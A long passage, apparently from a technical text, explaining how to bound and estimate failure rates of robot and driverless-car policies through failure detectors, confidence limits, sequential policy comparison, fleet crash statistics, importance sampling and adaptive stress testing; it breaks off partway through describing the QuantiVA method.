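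A world model can also fail to predict dangers that are absent from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on data from a simulated car that had never entered a certain unsafe region. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A detector that relies on such predictions will rate a dangerous action as safe.

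Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and to treat strong disagreement between them as a sign of danger. They tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack. The robot failed in 41 percent of runs with no override, 30 percent with an ordinary override, and 20 percent with theirs. Their version overrode 38 percent of the robot's actions, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary one, and the robot ran out of time in 8 percent of runs instead of 1 percent.

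Disagreement is an imperfect warning, because several networks can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks still agreed, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compared each prediction with what the camera showed a moment later. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, early enough for their system to steer away.

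*AnySafe* (2025) lets a person specify a failure with an example image. The system compares the current latent state with the latent state of that image and treats anything sufficiently similar as unsafe. This takes very little work, but the engineer has to trust that the network's similarity measure reflects what makes the situation dangerous. For example, a photograph of a spill on a wooden table might match other wooden tables better than other spills.

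All these detectors need a threshold, and moving it trades one kind of error for another. Seo and colleagues measured this for a car that had to stay out of a region missing from its training data:

| Disagreement threshold | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 4% | 15% |
| As calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 57% | 2% |

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, choose the threshold using examples of known hazards that they kept out of training. Suppose an engineer has 99 such examples and wants the detector to miss at most 5 percent of new hazards. The engineer sorts the examples by the detector's danger score and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest. The 5 percent guarantee holds if the new hazards come from the same distribution as the examples.

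For a permitted miss rate δ, this method needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, which is 19 for 5 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent. A team with a fairly safe policy may not have 999 failures on record, and failures it stages may not resemble those that happen in use.

A low miss rate can also require many false alarms. If the network that compresses the images discards the position of an obstacle, a safe action and a dangerous one can produce the same latent state, and no threshold can separate them. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If 120 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one, a detector that gives one verdict per cell has to flag at least 12 percent of safe actions to catch every danger in the data. Of the three designs they compared on a visual navigation task, the best used a separate network, trained only on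 safety labels, to compress the images for the detector.

### What a faulty detector does to the failure rate

Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of failures, whatever their type, and tests show that at most 0.3 percent of runs end in a failure that it detects. The detected failures are 80 percent of the real ones, so the real failure probability is at most

0.3% ÷ 0.8 = 0.375%

The correction depends on the 20 percent figure being accurate. If the engineers estimated it by testing the detector on 50 known failures, and the detector caught 40, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 66 to 90 percent. If the true rate is 66 percent, the limit rises to about 0.45 percent.

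The words "whatever their type" also matter. Suppose that 90 percent of a warehouse robot's failures are collisions with shelves and 10 percent are collisions with people, and that the detector catches eight in nine of the shelf collisions but none of those with people. It still misses 20 percent of failures overall, so a detected rate of 0.3 percent still means a real rate of up to 0.375 percent. But the robot could be hitting a person once in about 2,700 runs without the detector catching any of these collisions. If the robot then moves to a busier building, where half of its failures involve people, the detector will catch only 44 percent of failures, and the same detected rate would mean a real rate of up to 0.675 percent.

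False alarms cause the opposite problem. Let p be the true failure probability, m the share of failures that the detector misses, and f the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags. The share of runs it flags is

r = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, and the detector misses 20 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe runs. In a million runs, the detector catches 80 of the 100 failures and also flags 9,999 safe runs. It therefore flags about 1 percent of all runs, which is about 100 times the true failure rate, and fewer than one in 100 of the flagged runs is a real failure.

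An upper limit based on these alarms is valid, since false alarms can only raise it, but it is nearly useless for comparing policies. If engineers halved the number of failures, the expected number of alarms would fall only from 10,079 to about 10,040. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 from one batch of a million runs to the next, so the improvement would be too small to detect.

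In principle, engineers can solve the equation for p to subtract the false alarms. But if they believe f is 0.99 percent when it is really 1 percent, they will estimate a failure probability of 0.023 percent, more than twice the true value.

An error rate of this size is not unusual. When Nakamura and colleagues checked their system on a simulated car, it missed 1.4 percent of the unsafe states and flagged 2.7 percent of the safe ones. Because 22 percent of the states were unsafe, about nine in ten alarms were correct. If the error rates were the same for runs, and only 0.1 percent of runs failed, about 96 percent of alarms would be false.

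In practice, people can review the alarms. In the example with a million runs, they would watch 10,079 recordings and find the 80 real failures. The 20 missed failures would be among the roughly 990,000 unflagged recordings, and a reviewer choosing at random would have to watch about 50,000 of those to find one. Engineers therefore usually have to estimate the miss rate from failures they already know about.

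In Seo and colleagues' experiment with the car, the detector identified 95 percent of the unsafe states, although its 1,000 training runs contained no failures. It did this by detecting unfamiliar states, and the researchers had made sure that the unsafe region was unfamiliar. They could measure its accuracy only because they knew where that region was. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a detector can do without knowledge of what is unsafe.

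Nobody has listed the states in an "unknown unsafe set", but a person or an instrument must be able to recognise them. If a warehouse robot's noise slowly damaged the hearing of people nearby and nobody made the connection, every run would be labelled safe and the measured failure rate would be zero.

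## Bounding the failure probability by running the policy

An engineer who can run a policy and recognise a failed run can put an upper limit on the policy's failure probability without modelling the dynamics. Before the first run, the engineer fixes the version of the policy, the distribution D of conditions, the failure test and its time horizon, the number of runs N, and the accepted chance δ that the limit is wrong. The engineer then draws N sets of conditions independently from D and runs the policy once in each. For a car, one set might be a wet road, a speed of 13 m/s and a van that brakes suddenly. The engineer then calculates the limit from N, δ and the number of failed runs.

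### The limit after a clean record

Suppose no run fails. If the true failure probability is p, each run passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The engineer looks for the value ε at which a clean record would have a probability of only δ:

(1 − ε)^N = δ, so ε = 1 − δ^(1/N)

A policy that fails more often than ε would complete N runs without a failure with probability below δ. For 1,000 runs without a failure and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.30 percent. At this confidence level, 3/N is a good approximation of ε.

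The 95 percent confidence level means that if many teams test policies this way, at most about one in 20 will report a limit below the true failure probability. It does not mean that a particular policy's failure probability has a 95 percent chance of being within the reported limit, because that chance also depends on how good such policies usually are.

The formula does not include the number of state variables, so bounding the failure probability at 1 percent takes 299 clean runs for both a braking car with two variables and a car in traffic with 24. A grid of tests would need far more runs for the car in traffic than for the braking car.

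### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson limit extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. With k failures in N runs, it is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of δ:

Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N runs fail. When no runs fail (k = 0), the equation reduces to the earlier one for that case. In the earlier braking example, 20 of 2,000 tests ended in a collision, so the estimated failure probability is 1 percent, with an upper limit of 1.45 percent at 95 percent confidence.

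The usual margin of error, based on the normal distribution, is unsafe to use here. It is proportional to the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/N, where p̂ is the observed failure rate and N is the number of runs, so it is zero when no run fails, and even ten runs without a failure would seem to prove that the policy never fails.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid limit with a simpler formula:

p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

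*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) credits Okamoto with proving this bound for pass-or-fail outcomes in 1959. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it puts the failure probability below 3.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, a limit about 13 times the exact one. Its margin is wide enough to cover a policy that fails half the time, for which the number of failures varies most from one test to the next. The two methods nearly agree for such a policy, since 500 failures in 1,000 runs give an exact limit of 52.6 percent and a Hoeffding limit of 53.9 percent. But safety engineers usually work with policies that rarely fail, and for those Hoeffding needs many times more runs than the exact method to reach the same limit.

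| Upper limit to establish | Clean runs, exact, 95% confidence | Clean runs, exact, 99% confidence | Clean runs, Hoeffding, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 150 million |

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more runs. Reducing the limit on the failure probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs with the exact method and 100 times as many with Hoeffding's inequality. Even the exact method becomes impractical for very low failure rates, such as the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

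Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for quantities that are not pass or fail, such as the average cost of a run, if the engineer knows the smallest and largest possible values.

### CORE-RL: testing a sealed policy

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies these limits to policies that a supplier delivers as a black box. The tester can send an observation and receive an action, but cannot see the network's weights or the reward used in training. Both limits can be calculated without that information. The tester needs some assurance that the supplier will not change the policy afterwards, because a limit for one version doesn't apply to the next.

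The experiments use three simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. A four-legged "ant" has to run without exceeding a speed limit, and a car and a simpler point-shaped robot each have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. For each task, GS and colleagues trained four policies, using PPO, a related algorithm called TRPO, and a "Lagrangian" version of each. The Lagrangian versions add a safety penalty that grows during training while the average safety cost is above 25.

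A run fails if it does not achieve its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget d, which is 100 in the main experiments. Each policy made 10,000 runs in each setting. It passes if the Clopper–Pearson limit on its failure probability is at most 5 percent, at 90 percent confidence. Without added noise, the limits were:

| Training method | Ant | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% |
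| PPO with safety penalty | 81.8% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| TRPO | 99.9% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| TRPO with safety penalty | 1.0% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Only two of the 12 policies passed. The failure test includes safety because a policy can reach the goal and still be unsafe. On the car and point tasks, the TRPO policies without a penalty reached the goal in every run but exceeded the safety budget in 20 percent of car runs and 12 percent of point runs.

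The ant experiment shows why the test also counts failures to reach the goal. Without noise, the PPO ant exceeded its safety budget in 97.5 percent of runs. When GS and colleagues added 5 percent random noise to its sensor readings, it never exceeded the budget in 10,000 runs. Counting only safety violations would have put its failure probability below 0.05 percent. But the ant now failed its task in 85.7 percent of runs because they ended early, before it could build up much cost.

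The combined test counts a robot as failing even if it stops safely in front of a blocked corridor. The penalised PPO car failed 13.7 percent of runs by this test but exceeded its safety budget in only 3.7 percent. The combined test's upper limit on the failure probability also holds for the probability of a safety violation, but it can be much too high, so testers should report both counts.

The choice of budget matters just as much. GS and colleagues recalculated the limits for the penalised TRPO car under mild perturbations. Averaged over nine settings, the limit was 2.3 percent with a budget of 250, 5.2 percent with 100, 22 percent with 50 and 46 percent with 25. The training had aimed for an average cost of 25, but many individual runs can exceed 25 even when the average stays near it.

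Their limits on average reward show how loose Hoeffding's inequality can be. The point robot trained with penalised TRPO earned an average of 21.7 points per run, but Hoeffding's inequality guaranteed only that the true average was above −278, because the calculation assumed that rewards could vary over a range of 20,000 points. This figure is a limit on the average, so a single run can score lower, although GS and colleagues describe it as the minimum reward the policy would receive.

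An appendix gives the number of runs needed to establish a 5 percent limit at 90 percent confidence:

| Failures observed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | 45 | 77 | 105 | 132 | 306 | 2,275 |

The last column corresponds to an observed failure rate of 4.4 percent. The closer a policy's failure probability is to the threshold, the more runs it takes to show that it is below it.

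### Does a limit for each setting cover the whole grid?

GS and colleagues repeated the test with noise in the sensors, the motors or both. Most of their grids combine three levels of sensor noise with three levels of motor noise, which makes nine settings. For random noise, the levels are 0, 5 and 10 percent.

Sensor noise caused more failures than motor noise. Adding 5 percent Gaussian noise to the penalised TRPO car's sensors raised its failure rate from 4.6 to 74 percent of runs, while 10 percent noise in its motors made no clear difference. The penalised TRPO ant was sensitive to both, failing 92 percent of runs with 5 percent sensor noise and 13 percent with 5 percent motor noise.

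If each of the nine limits has a 10 percent chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be far above 10 percent. GS and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. Each limit then has an error chance of about 1.1 percent, and all nine hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. The correction raises the limits only slightly, but it can change the result in a close case. The penalised TRPO car failed 460 of 10,000 runs without noise, and correcting for nine settings raises its limit from 4.88 to 5.10 percent, which turns a pass into a fail.

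The largest of the nine limits is also an upper limit on the overall failure probability, however often each of the nine settings occurs in use.

The guarantee covers only the noise levels tested, although GS and colleagues call the result a certified region and shade it as an area in their plots. The penalised TRPO ant failed 0.8 percent of runs with no sensor noise and 92 percent at the next level tested. If its failure rate changes continuously with noise, it must cross the 5 percent threshold somewhere between those two levels, but the tests don't show where.

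Filling in the gaps would require another assumption, for instance that a larger disturbance never makes a policy safer. The paper's own results contradict that assumption, since delaying the PPO car's actions by five time steps reduced its failure rate from 19.5 to 12.4 percent.

Some of the pattern in the grids is also chance. The penalised TRPO car passes with 5 or 10 percent Gaussian motor noise and fails without any, but the failure counts were 444 and 435 with noise and 460 without, and repeated tests of a single setting would often differ by that much. GS and colleagues describe this car as unreliable under delay, but it passes in seven of the 12 delay settings in their tables.

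One set of tests used bounded "adversarial" perturbations, which hardly affected the car even at a nominal size of 0.06 in the sensors, although Gaussian noise of 0.05 had ruined its performance. Evidently, either the attack was weak or the two scales are not comparable. The bound on the failure probability applies only to perturbations generated in that way, and a stronger attack of the same size could cause far more failures.

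A tester who cares about the whole range of noise levels can instead draw a new level for each run from the distribution expected in use. This gives one failure count and one limit, needs no correction, and includes the levels in between. But the limit applies to the average failure probability, so it can be low even if the policy always fails at a rare noise level.

### Trials on physical robots

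A simulator can easily produce 10,000 runs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers working with physical robots commonly base their results on 20 to 30. Gao and colleagues calculate that, at 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on the failure probability is 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50.

If each run takes five minutes, including the reset, the 2,995 failure-free runs needed for a limit of 0.1 percent take about 250 hours. Gao and colleagues' AutoEval system resets the scene and scores each run automatically. One of its robot stations completed about 850 drawer-task runs a day, with three human interventions in 24 hours. At that pace, 2,995 runs take three and a half days. But its designers put the scoring networks into use once they exceeded 95 percent accuracy, which is far too low for a limit of 0.1 percent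 unless people review the recordings.

### Comparing two policies as the trials come in

Developers often want to know which of two policies is better before they need a precise failure rate for either. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 356 trials per policy, with a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Larger differences take fewer trials, but developers don't know the size in advance. A sequential test lets them check after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

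Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present such a test, called N-SCORE. In each round, the old and the new policy make one run each and receive scores r_old and r_new between 0 and 1. The evidence X starts at 1, and each round changes it to

X × (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old))

The weight ξ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the round counts and may depend only on earlier rounds. The test declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false declaration. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

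Suppose the scores are pass or fail and ξ stays at 0.5. A round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, a round in which only the old one succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins in a row for the new policy raise X to 25.6, which ends the test.

If the new policy is no better, the average of r_new − r_old is zero or negative, so X does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. This bound holds whenever the developers stop, so checking early does not add to the risk of error.

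Snyder and colleagues applied the test to recorded trials from a large study of robot arms. The original plan was to run 50 trials per policy on five hardware tasks, or 500 in total. STEP, a sequential test designed for pass-or-fail results, needed 376. N-SCORE needed 286 because it could use partial credit for completed steps. WSR, an older method that also accepts partial credit, needed slightly fewer, at 260, so most of the saving came from partial credit and early stopping. In simulation, N-SCORE needed 598 runs instead of 2,000.

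N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on some reinforcement learning policies. It needed 267 runs per policy to separate PPO from another algorithm, DDPG, at balancing a pendulum, while WSR needed 677. Neither method could separate two other algorithms on that task in 1,000 runs, because both policies earned the maximum reward every time.

The guarantee limits the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. It is easy to misread this as the chance that a declared improvement is false, and one theorem in the paper wrongly states it that way. Suppose a team tests 100 changes, of which ten help, and the test detects all ten. It may also approve 5 percent of the other 90, or about 4.5 changes, so nearly a third of the declared improvements would be false.

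Comparing two policies over a few runs also establishes little about their safety. N-SCORE distinguished two policies on a simulated fruit-handling task after ten runs each, but even ten runs without a failure leave an upper limit of 26 percent on the failure probability. Scores that give partial credit for progress don't measure danger, so a policy can have a better average score and still cause more accidents.

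Comparing seven policies pairwise takes 21 comparisons, and comparing 15 takes 105. A Bonferroni correction that divides a 10 percent error chance among 21 pairs leaves less than 0.5 percent for each. Badithela and colleagues test each pair with N-SCORE, but once a comparison is settled, they reassign its share of the error chance to the unsettled ones. Their method also directs new trials to pairs it has not yet separated. Developers can use simulator results to choose where to start, and a misleading simulator adds trials without invalidating the ranking. On hardware data for four policies, the method needed about half as many trials as Bonferroni.

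The method leaves a ranking incomplete when the evidence is weak. After 5,106 trials of seven policies from RoboArena, a shared benchmark of real robot arms, the method could not separate the top five. The benchmark's own leaderboard formula ranked all seven, but it had ordered the policies in second to fifth place differently after 2,450 trials.

### Errors that spoil a limit

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Suppose a team tests a car 50 times a day for 20 days, and the road's grip each day determines whether the car can stop. If all 1,000 runs are clean, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.30 percent on the failure probability. But the team has sampled only 20 days, so the limit on the share of dangerous days is 13.9 percent. Gao and colleagues warn that a shared setup or operator can also link trials, and that an episode of 1,000 steps is still only one trial.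 In a simulator, testers can avoid most of this dependence by starting each run afresh with new random conditions, as GS and colleagues do.

Stopping when the result looks good is a subtler mistake. GS and colleagues suggest in their appendix that testers could save effort by adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. But the Clopper–Pearson limit is guaranteed to hold only if the number of runs does not depend on the results. A tester who used their table this way would stop with a pass after 45 runs with no failures, 77 with at most one, 105 with at most two, or 132 with at most three. A policy with a true failure probability of 5 percent would then have about a 20 percent chance of passing, twice the stated 10 percent.

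Restarting the count after each failure is even worse. A policy that fails 5 percent of the time will produce 59 clean runs in a row after about 390 runs on average, so a team that keeps restarting is sure to reach 95 percent confidence eventually, even though the policy hasn't improved. The remedy is to fix N in advance, divide δ among the planned checks, or use a method that is valid at any stopping time. Dividing a δ of 10 percent equally among four checks raises the number of clean runs required at the first check from 45 to 72.

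A similar error arises when developers test many policies and report the best. Training usually produces a series of saved versions. If 20 versions each fail 5 percent of the time and each makes 59 runs, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one completes them all without a failure. With a Bonferroni correction, a version would have to complete 117 runs without a failure to pass. It takes fewer runs in total to choose the best version on the first set of runs and then test only that version on 59 new runs.

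Some experiments have this problem in a less obvious form. GS and colleagues analysed 13 grids for each of four training methods, or 52 in total. Each grid has up to a 10 percent chance of containing a limit that is too low, so about five could contain one, although such a limit would not necessarily change a verdict.

Finally, the test conditions may be the ones the policy trained on. A warehouse robot that has memorised 200 floor plans can pass 3,000 independent runs on them. The resulting limit on its failure probability is correct for those plans, but not necessarily for a new building. Gao and colleagues report an extreme case in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Models that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time dropped to 0 percent when researchers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. In the CORE-RL experiments, a "mild" change to the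 layout raised the penalised TRPO car's failure rate from 4.6 to 18.9 percent. Testers can guard against this by keeping some buildings, roads or objects out of training and drawing the test conditions from those.

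## Measuring failures too rare to wait for

Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. They treated each mile as a separate trial and applied the formula for a clean record of test runs. At 95 percent confidence, the number of miles needed without a death is

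ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)

or about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years.

That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Cars that are 20 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing it, or 215 billion miles if they are 5 percent safer. Measuring less serious outcomes takes far less driving. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

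### What fleet records can settle

Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 275 million miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Its published percentages imply these counts:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
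|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain the differences in the first two rows. The injury figure for human drivers is corrected for unreported crashes, but without that correction the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

Waymo had only three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is between about 85 and 99 percent. Classification is a bigger worry, because Waymo relies on police reports for this category and marks a crash as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes among the unknowns would double the count and lower the reduction to 90 percent.

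A less favourable comparison, discussed in the newsletter Changing Lanes, comes from Hunter College and the non-profit Open Plans. They put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. A single incident makes up a third of their case, which implies about three crashes, and with so few, chance alone would allow a ratio from 0.3 to 4.4. Even that range excludes the 95 percent reduction found in the other comparison, so the two must use very different human rates or count serious injuries differently.

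The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers had to judge from each company report whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash, and across all companies they kept only 22 percent of 736 crashes. Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

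Insurance claims don't require that judgement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. It also had 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, so newer cars do not explain the result. Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so no such figures exist for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the US government, but it can compare only the mix of crash types.

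Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to show whether their death rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles or so, and Waymo was not directly responsible for either. A Berkeley researcher calculated from these figures that Waymo's death rate was higher than that of average American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. But two deaths in 127 million miles are compatible with a true rate between one in 18 million miles and one in 524 million, a range that includes the human rate.

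The division also uses mismatched units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person, their combined rate is one death per 200 miles. A fleet that owned only one of the cars would have a rate of one death per 100 miles, although the driving was the same. The human average divides deaths by the miles driven by all the vehicles, while the Berkeley calculation divides deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars by Waymo's miles alone.

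Kalra and Paddock's best case requires 275 million miles with no deaths, but two deaths raise the requirement to 578 million. Waymo added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 578 million in about a year and a half, provided there were no further deaths. Phil Koopman, an engineer interviewed by Zipper, has estimated that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it does not yet have enough miles to judge deaths alone.

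Critics also point out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers, so there are fewer people aboard to hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by as much as injuries did. Another objection is that the cars have mostly kept to streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. This limits the result to such streets but doesn't make it wrong there.

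Koopman's objection about software is harder to answer. He thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because miles driven on the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions, since splitting them would make its estimates less precise. A version in use for three months would cover about 50 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper limit on its death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the average for human drivers.

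### Making failures common and correcting for it

An engineer who wants the failure rate before release can make failures more frequent in testing and then correct for having done so. The technique is called importance sampling. The engineer draws test conditions x from an altered distribution with density q(x), instead of the density d(x) that applies in use. Each failed run then counts as

w(x) = d(x) / q(x)

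failures instead of one. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights over the failed runs, divided by the number of runs N. If a condition is 50 times as common in the tests as on the road, a failure under it counts as one fiftieth.

Suppose one braking encounter in 1,000 happens on a slippery road, and the car crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others. Its failure probability is then p = 1 in 10,000. With ordinary runs, the standard error as a fraction of the true value is

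√((1 − p) / (pN))

Getting this down to 10 percent takes about a million runs, of which about 100 end in a crash.

Now suppose the engineers run every test on a slippery road. One run in ten crashes, which makes failure 1,000 times likelier, and each crash has a weight of 1/1,000. If 90 of 900 runs crash, the estimate is

(90 / 900) × (1 / 1,000) = 0.0001

The relative standard error is √(0.9 / (0.1 × 900)), which is again 10 percent. At two minutes per simulation, the 900 runs take 30 hours, and the million ordinary runs would take almost four years.

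The method does not require equations for the car. The weight is the ratio of a run's probability in use to its probability in the tests. Both probabilities are products over the run's steps, so every factor the engineers did not change cancels. If they changed only how often roads are slippery, they need the real frequency of slippery roads, but not a formula for how tyres behave on them.

### How altered conditions can hide failures

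Suppose the car has a second fault. On dry roads, a low sun sometimes blinds its camera, causing a crash in one encounter out of 5,000. The true failure probability is now 0.0003. The engineers who test only on slippery roads will never see this fault, so they will still get an estimate of about 0.0001 with a standard error of 10 percent. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

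The usual safeguard is to include some ordinary conditions. Suppose the engineers make 900 runs on slippery roads and 100 in ordinary traffic. Crashes on slippery roads now have a weight of about 1/900, and crashes on dry roads a weight of 10. But only about 2 percent of such tests will include a dry-road crash. In the other 98 percent, the estimate is still about 0.0001, and its standard error doesn't reflect the missing crashes because the engineers calculate it from the crashes they saw. When a dry-road crash does happen, it adds 10/1,000 to the estimate, making it more than 30 times too high. The estimates average out to the right value over many tests, but that doesn't help a team that runs the test once.

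A sounder plan is to bound the probability of each kind of crash separately. The slippery-road runs provide the bound for slippery roads. Showing that the failure probability on dry roads is below 1 in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 crash-free runs, as many as without importance sampling, so the method saves runs only for dangers that the engineers already suspect.

Long runs are also a problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios from all its steps. If the engineers slightly alter another driver's behaviour at each of 100 steps, so that each ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight of a run can range from about 0.00003 to about 14,000. A few runs with huge weights may then determine the whole estimate.

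### A second learner that looks for crashes

Adaptive stress testing can find dangers that nobody suspected. Researchers first developed it for systems that keep aircraft from colliding. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

The policy under test stays fixed while a second learner controls the disturbances, such as pedestrians' movements and errors in the car's sensors. This learner earns a reward for causing a crash, but each disturbance carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely disturbances lose more points. The penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the crash with the highest score is also the most likely one.

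For a normally distributed sensor error, the penalty is half the square of the error in standard deviations, apart from a constant. One error of three standard deviations adds 4.5 to the penalty, while three errors of one standard deviation add 1.5 in total. Training therefore favors several small, plausible errors over a single implausible one. In the crossing experiment, a deep reinforcement learning version found crashes that were more probable than those a tree search found, and it used fewer calls to the simulator.

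These crashes do not show how often the policy fails. If the learner causes 500 crashes in 10,000 simulations, the 5 percent rate measures how good the learner is at causing crashes. Knowing how likely those crashes are is not enough either. If the most likely crash has a probability of one in 10 million and is the only way to crash, the failure probability is also one in 10 million. But if there are 10,000 other ways to crash that are about as likely, the failure probability is about one in 1,000. And if the search finds no crashes, there may still be some in situations it did not try.

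The search can suggest where to concentrate the tests. The engineers can then make those conditions more common and use importance sampling to estimate the crash rate from the resulting crashes.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined the two ideas in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*). Starting from records of real driving, they trained the other vehicles in a simulation to make dangerous manoeuvres against the car under test. They used importance weights to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

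Training such vehicles is hard because very few steps in an ordinary drive affect whether there is a crash. In a run of 600 steps, perhaps five matter, and the learning signal from those five is lost among the rest. The researchers removed the harmless steps from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense". Intervening only at critical moments also keeps the weights manageable, because every step without intervention contributes a ratio of 1. If a driver would cut in with probability 1 percent and the tester raises this to 50 percent, that decision contributes a ratio of 0.02.

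In a test of the method, a real automated car drove on highway and urban test tracks while an augmented-reality system added simulated traffic around it. The method measured the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

The method's speed depends on guessing correctly which moments are critical. The other vehicles behave normally at moments that look harmless, so failures at those moments still appear at their natural rate. That makes the method safer than testing only on slippery roads, but these failures take as long to find as in ordinary testing. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) worked on this problem in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning*. They used several stand-in models of the car to design the tests and adjusted the mixture to suit the car they were testing.

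### QuantiVA: a map of safe and failing conditions

An overall failure rate doesn't show which conditions cause the failures. In *QuantiVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2024) divide a traffic scenario into parts they can certify and parts where the car fails. They tested Interfuser, a driving system that learned mainly by imitation. But the method only needs to run the system, so it would work equally well on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

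A set of numbers θ describes each version of a scenario. In the emergency braking scenario, θ includes the speed of the car ahead, how hard it brakes, and eight weather settings such as fog and the height of the sun. The simulator returns ρ(θ), the smallest distance between Interfuser's car and any other road user during the run. The run is safe if ρ(θ) is at least 0.2 m. The method assumes that the same θ always produces the same run.

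The procedure has four steps:

1. Run at least 1,000 simulations and train a small neural network f to predict ρ(θ) from θ. The network is a *surrogate*, a simple substitute for the simulator and the driving system together.
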